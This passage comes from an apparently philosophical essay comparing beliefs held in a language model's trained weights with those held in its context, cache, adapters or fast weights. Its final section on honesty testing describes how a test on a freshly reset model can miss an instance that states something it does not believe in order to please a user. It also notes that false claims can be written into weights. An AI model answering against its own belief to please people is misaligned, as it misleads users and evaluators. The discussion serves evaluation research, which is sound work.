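The cache is a harder case, but one can also read its keys and values as the weights of a small network, as *HyperMLP* did. *Fast Weights Recurrent Transformer* (2026) builds a model on this description. A cache of limited size normally drops its oldest entries, whereas this model learns to revise entries according to their content. It could retrieve items hidden in texts so long that models with the usual cache failed.

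Information can also pass from one form to the other. *vSFT* (2026), which uses a hypernetwork like Doc-to-LoRA's, calls this a fast-to-slow pathway. Skianis and Likas cite another method, In-Context Compilation, which calculates the weight change with a formula.

However, the word "exactly" in premise 1 is accurate for the arithmetic but seldom for the model's behavior. The implied weight change reproduces the document's effect exactly for only one question, and adapters that serve many questions only approximate that effect.

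### Learning without changing a weight

An older result supports the argument from the opposite direction, by showing that activations can hold what training would normally store in weights. Cotter and Conwell (1990), in *Fixed-weight networks can learn*, proved that recurrent networks with fixed weights can approximate the weight-changing algorithms used to train other networks, and concluded that a system can learn without changing its connections.

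Younger and Redd (2010), in *Computing by Means of Physics-Based Optical Neural Networks*, describe working examples. In their hardware, a gray patch dims a beam of light, and the darkness of the patch serves as the weight. Changing the patches is slow and changing the brightness of the beams is fast, so they wanted all the learning to happen in the light. One of their networks, PlanTran, has 29 neurons and 100 fixed connections, and can learn functions of the form

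y = σ(wx), with w between −4 and 4

where σ squeezes any number into the range from 0 to 1. An ordinary network would store w as a weight and correct it after each example:

w ← w + η(y − ŷ)ŷ(1 − ŷ)x

Here ŷ is the network's current prediction, and the correction is a gradient step on the squared error. PlanTran's fixed connections carry out a learning rule of this kind, but what the network learns about w circulates as a signal. PlanTran settled after 13 steps on average, about as fast as ordinary training. A second network, BooLean, could learn any of 14 logical functions, such as AND or NOR, depending on the feedback it received.

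The same quantity can be a weight in one network and an activation in another, and the same rule can set it from the same examples in both. A belief learned by gradient descent is therefore not necessarily stored in the weights. A belief held in activations can also persist without constant correction. In *Dynamical learning of dynamics* (2019), networks with static weights learned new patterns by imitation and kept producing them after the teaching signal stopped.

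The theorem guarantees only an approximation and does not specify how to build the network, which is usually larger than the one it imitates because it has to contain the learning algorithm. *Fixed-weight on-line learning* (Younger, Conwell and Cotter, 1999) describes the weights as encoding a way of learning and the signals as storing the knowledge, much as short-term memory does.

### Parameters as states that hardly move

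Control engineers face a similar choice when they design a controller for a machine they do not fully understand. Suppose the controller has to keep a quantity y near zero by choosing an input u, without knowing how strongly the input acts:

yₜ₊₁ = yₜ + b·uₜ + noise

Normally y would count as a state, because it changes at every step, and b as a parameter. Åström (1987), in *Adaptive Control*, describes a theory that lists b among the states. It gives b the equation

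db/dt = 0

and a probability distribution for the unknown value. If b might drift, the engineer adds a random term to the right-hand side. The controller then estimates everything together, and Åström notes that it makes no distinction between parameters and other states.

Listing b as an uncertain state changes what the controller does. If it knew b, the best input would be −y/b. With an estimate b̂ and a standard deviation s, the input that minimizes the expected squared error one step ahead is

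u = −b̂y / (b̂² + s²)

For y = 1 and b̂ = 0.5, a controller that treats its estimate as exact would choose −2. One that accounts for uncertainty of s = 0.5 chooses −1. A controller that plans further ahead also makes test moves to learn more about b.

This supports the argument only in part. Whether a number counts as a parameter does depend on how the engineer models the system, but b keeps its own equation, so it still differs from y in how it changes. Engineers also have practical reasons to separate the two, since they can calculate the optimal controller only in very simple cases. Ordinary adaptive controllers therefore assume that parameters vary slowly and use the current estimates as if they were exact. The extended Kalman filter, a common shortcut, does estimate states and parameters together, but *Asymptotic behavior of the extended Kalman filter as a parameter estimator* (Ljung,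 1979) showed that its estimates can be biased or can diverge.

### What counts as working the same way

Premise 2 rests on the idea that what makes something a belief is what it does. Clark and Chalmers (1998) gave a well-known defense of this idea in *The Extended Mind*. In their example, Inga hears about an exhibition, recalls that the museum is on 53rd Street and walks there. Otto, who has Alzheimer's disease, always carries a notebook in which he writes useful information. He looks up the museum's address in it and walks there too.

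Inga had a belief about the address even before she recalled it. Philosophers call this a standing belief, as opposed to an occurrent belief, which the person is actively thinking. Clark and Chalmers argue that Otto also had the standing belief before he opened the notebook, because the entry guides his actions as Inga's memory guides hers, and that it makes no difference where the information is located.

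The distinction between standing and occurrent belief does not match the distinction between a model's weights and its context. A sentence about Ghent can sit in the cache for thousands of tokens before anyone asks for the address. Until then, Ghent in the context and Lyon in the weights are both candidates for standing beliefs. Only the activations that produce an answer resemble an occurrent belief.

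Clark and Chalmers name four features that make Otto's case clear. He rarely acts without consulting the notebook when its information is relevant, he can get at the information easily, he accepts it automatically, and he consciously accepted it in the past. They regard the last feature as debatable. They would also hesitate to credit Otto with a standing belief if he had consulted a guidebook only once. A document pasted into one conversation is like the guidebook, while an adapter or saved cache that an operator loads every day is more like the notebook. The comparison therefore does not depend on whether the information is stored as weights.

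This exposes the argument's main weakness, which is that "work the same way" changes its meaning between the premises. The evidence for premise 1 shows that context and training can leave numbers that enter the same arithmetic. Premise 2 is plausible only if the phrase means that two beliefs play the same role, which includes the inferences they support and how they respond to new evidence. In Otto's case, a belief plays the same role in a different form. Beliefs with the same form can also play different roles. AlphaEdit and fine-tuning both wrote false claims into trained weights, but only the fine-tuned claims mostly survived a challenge. Li and colleagues found that two descriptions of the same coin tosses, both in the prompt, could lead to the same prediction and then to different revisions.

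Experiments can test whether an adapter gives a belief the broad role that premise 2 requires. In *Training language models on first-person reactions can instil the beliefs behind them* (2026), researchers trained adapters to give models beliefs about themselves, then tested the models on tasks unrelated to the training. In most comparisons, models trained to believe they were worthless stated a need of their own 12.5 to 15.3 percentage points less often than models trained to believe they were worthy. The other pairs of beliefs had smaller effects on this task, so the result reflects the particular belief. But on several other measures, such as confidence and giving up on hard problems, it mattered only whether the belief was negative or positive. The adapters therefore gave the beliefs part of the expected role, but also changed the models' general tone.

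Gertler (2007), in *Overextending the mind?*, agrees that Otto's notebook plays a role relevantly similar to that of Inga's memory, but infers that neither contains any part of the mind, which she takes to consist only of occurrent attitudes and experiences. Applied to language models, this view would make weights, caches and adapters mere stores, so there would not be two kinds of standing belief to compare. Predicting what the model will say would still require knowing how the stores differ.

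### Five ways of storing one sentence

The table scores five mechanisms on the six differences between Lyon and Ghent. Each question is worded so that a sentence in an ordinary prompt gets a "yes". The entries apply to the usual practice, where the software resets everything except the adapter and the trained weights after each conversation.

| Question | Key-value cache | Linear-attention state | TTT-E2E weights | Saved adapter | Trained weights |
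|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Did it arrive after training? | Yes | Yes | Yes | Yes | No |
| Is it outside the weight matrices? | Yes | Partly | No | No | No |
| Does it go when the conversation ends? | Yes | Yes | Yes | No | No |
| Does only one copy have it? | Yes | Yes | Yes | Partly | No |
| Can the model return to the source text? | Yes | No | Partly | No | No |
| Can an operator easily remove all of it? | Yes | Yes | Yes | Yes | No |
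| Score (yes = 1, partly = ½) | 6 | 4½ | 4½ | 2½ | 0 |

Linear attention is marked "partly" because its memory can be treated as a list or a matrix, depending on how the multiplication is grouped. TTT-E2E can return to a sentence only while that sentence is in the attention window. The operator decides how many copies of the model load an adapter. The last question is about removing a whole document, because removing one sentence from a state or an adapter is much harder.

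The scores run from 6 to 0, and three mechanisms fall in between, which seems to support the view that the difference is one of degree. But counting every question equally is arbitrary, and the linear-attention state and the TTT-E2E weights get the same total from different answers. Some of the answers also depend on how people usually use a mechanism. If an operator saves a linear-attention state and loads it into a hundred copies, the third and fourth answers change even though the state is the same. The answer about the source text would not change, because the state has not kept the individual words.

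### Drawing the line by time or by copies

Someone who wants to keep a sharp distinction can argue that a single feature decides it. Duration is an obvious candidate because a belief that lasts can guide many actions. Constancy is also the first of the features that make Otto's notebook count as holding his beliefs, and duration separates parameters from states in ordinary adaptive control.

However, a contextual belief can outlast a trained one. Suppose a company writes in its assistant's standing instructions that the office is in Ghent, and keeps that sentence while replacing the underlying model three times. The claim enters through the context in every conversation, yet it outlasts three sets of trained weights. Also, in designs with several update speeds, any cut-off between short-lived and long-lived is a choice.

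Classifying beliefs by whether every copy of a model shares them is useful in practice. A false claim in the trained weights can reach any user, and a tester who finds it in one copy has found it in all of them, whereas a false claim in one conversation affects one user. But this distinction does not always match the one between weights and context. The company's standing instructions reach every copy through the context, and an adapter made for one customer puts information into the weights of a single copy.

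*Safin-1* (2026) is a counterexample to both proposals if they are meant to track where a belief is stored. Its developers froze all the parameters of a recurrent language model and trained only a "Safety State", which they placed in the model's memory bank. The bank also holds snapshots of the recurrent state that the model saves every 512 tokens as it reads. Training therefore produced a lasting state that every copy of the model can start with, but that has the form of a memory of something the model has read. The developers could also switch this state off for comparison, which nobody can do with a fact that pretraining spread across the weights.

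### Drawing it by source or by flexibility

Provenance has support from a philosophical position that Clark and Chalmers discuss. Hilary Putnam and Tyler Burge argued that what a belief is about depends partly on the believer's history. If two people behave identically, but one grew up with water and the other with a different substance that looks and tastes the same, then their beliefs that "water is wet" are about different things. Similarly, a belief that came from thousands of articles might differ from one that came from a single pasted document, even if the model's present state were the same.

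If a belief's source means its actual history, the line can exist without affecting what a model does. Suppose a developer computes the Ghent adapter before release and adds it to the weights. Later, a user's software computes the same adapter from the same document and adds it to another copy of the original model. Both copies then have the same weights and will respond identically to everything, so someone could tell the two beliefs apart from their histories but not by testing the models.

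If "source" means the source the model itself can identify, a difference in source does affect behavior, but it no longer matches the distinction between context and training. Attaching a label and a description to encoded text let models recognize it much better after it had gone into their weights. Conversely, Sutradhar and Roger trained a model to accept claims from its prompt, usually without citing the prompt. Clark and Chalmers quote a science fiction novel in which a character used to plug into a computer system to get information. Now the information simply comes to mind, and the character can no longer tell which thoughts are the system's.

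Flexibility of use has better evidence behind it. Models could reverse facts in their prompt but almost never reversed facts learned through ordinary fine-tuning, and supporting inferences is part of a belief's role. Clark and Chalmers describe Lucy, whose memory is poorly connected to the rest of her mind. They say that she still believes what she can retrieve, but that they would be more reluctant to say so if she had to struggle and often failed. A model that can name the firm's city but cannot name the firm from its registration number is somewhere between these cases.

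Yet the difference disappears when developers add written-out reversals to the training data. Context can also be the less useful source. TTT-E2E, for example, failed to recall pass-keys from outside its window. Flexibility therefore separates well-stored information from badly stored information, and either kind can come from context or from training.

### Drawing it by what set the write rule

The remaining proposal is that a belief is parametric if people chose the rule that turned the text into stored numbers, and contextual if training produced that rule. For Lyon, engineers chose the rule when they set up pretraining as gradient descent on the next-token loss. For Ghent, training produced much of the rule, because the slow weights determine which key, value and write strength each token gets.

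This proposal ignores the form of storage, so turning a list into a matrix is no objection to it. It also captures a real dependence, since the slow weights affect what is stored from a document, while nothing a user pastes in can change how pretraining stored Lyon. Fixed-weight learners have the same structure, with the learning method in the weights and what is learned in the signals. The proposal would also help explain why models can reverse facts given in their prompt.

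Dynamic evaluation is a counterexample. It takes ordinary gradient steps on a user's document with an ordinary trained model, so the engineers' rule writes Ghent into the weights. The proposal would count the result as parametric even if the software discards it a minute later. TTT-E2E is a mixed case, because its designers chose the inner loss while the outer loop set the starting weights. The edits that Skianis and Likas studied fit neither description, because other AI systems selected what to write into a model's weights.

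The context can change the write rule too. If page one of a document warns that the addresses in the appendix are out of date, the deeper layers may compute different keys and values for the appendix. A defender could rightly answer that training gave the model this ability, but engineers' choices set the rules for training in the same way. Each stage of learning works under rules from the stage before it, and some designs have more than two stages. The proposal gives a clear order between any two stages, which the other proposals don't, but it doesn't divide all beliefs into two classes.

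### Whether a belief belongs to a model or to an instance

Clark and Chalmers also imagine Twin Otto, a physical duplicate of Otto whose notebook lists the museum on 51st Street. He believes the museum is on 51st Street and walks there, although his brain is the same as Otto's. Copies of a language model are in the same position whenever they have the same weights but different text in context.

Smolin and Wilder mention a third candidate for what holds a belief, something between the base model and the running instance, such as the model while it plays a particular persona. Their experiment, described at the outset, compared only the base model and the instance. They started five separate continuations from each piece of reasoning. The shared reasoning would explain almost none of the variation in answers if the instances were repeating a belief of the base model with some noise, and all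 of it if the reasoning fixed the answer completely. It explained about half.

Smolin and Wilder also used an instance's stated probabilities to predict its decisions, and its decisions to predict its probabilities. Evidence from another instance that had reasoned separately about the same case usually had some predictive power, but evidence from the same instance generally worked better, sometimes by a large margin. Both levels are therefore useful for prediction, and they do not claim to settle which one really has the beliefs. Their instances all had the same facts and differed only in how they happened to reason. An instance that had read that the firm had moved to Ghent would probably have differed from the others much more.

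Fast weights complicate this comparison, which identifies a model with a particular set of weights. A TTT-E2E system has its own weights after reading 1,000 tokens, so under this definition every long conversation creates a new model. An adapter made from one conversation can also later be loaded into every copy. It would be clearer to call a belief model-level if every copy starts a conversation with it, whatever form it takes, and instance-level if a single copy acquired it during the conversation. *Safin-1*'s trained state would then belong to the model, and the weights that TTT-E2E changes during a conversation would belong to the instance.

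### Honesty tests on a freshly reset model

An honesty test compares what a model says, usually under some pressure, with what it believes. Which belief the tester measures therefore affects the result. Geng and colleagues write a change of stated belief as

p(y | x, ∅) → p(y | x, c)

where y is the answer to a question x, ∅ is an empty context and c is everything the model has accumulated. They define a change of behavior in the same way, with the choice of an action in place of the answer. A test on a freshly reset model measures only the left-hand side.

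A tester who uses that result to judge an instance mid-task could make two mistakes. An instance that has read about the move and sincerely answers "Ghent" would look dishonest, because the reset model believes Lyon. An instance that believes Ghent but answers "Lyon" to please the user would look honest.

With an ordinary transformer, the tester can avoid both mistakes by putting the same text back in the prompt. When a recurrent state or a set of fast weights has accumulated over many sessions, the operator may not have kept the text, and the tester then needs the saved state itself. The tester can load it into several copies of the model, ask some of them neutral questions to establish the belief, and put the others under pressure. Separate copies matter because each question also changes the state, so asking about the belief first could affect later answers. This is Smolin and Wilder's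 branching method, with a saved state in place of a shared piece of reasoning.

The tester also has to specify what "reset" means. A recurrent model may return to a state of zeros, and a TTT-E2E model to its trained starting weights. A deployed system may return to either of these with an adapter or a persistent state already loaded. These starting points can contain different beliefs, so an honesty score from one does not necessarily apply to the others.

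A reset test still gives evidence about the beliefs every copy starts with and about whether the model misreports them. It is weaker evidence about an assistant that keeps its state for weeks, because the assistant's beliefs and conduct may both have changed since the test. Testing saved states from actual use would help, but each state comes from one history, and no sample could cover all the histories users might produce.
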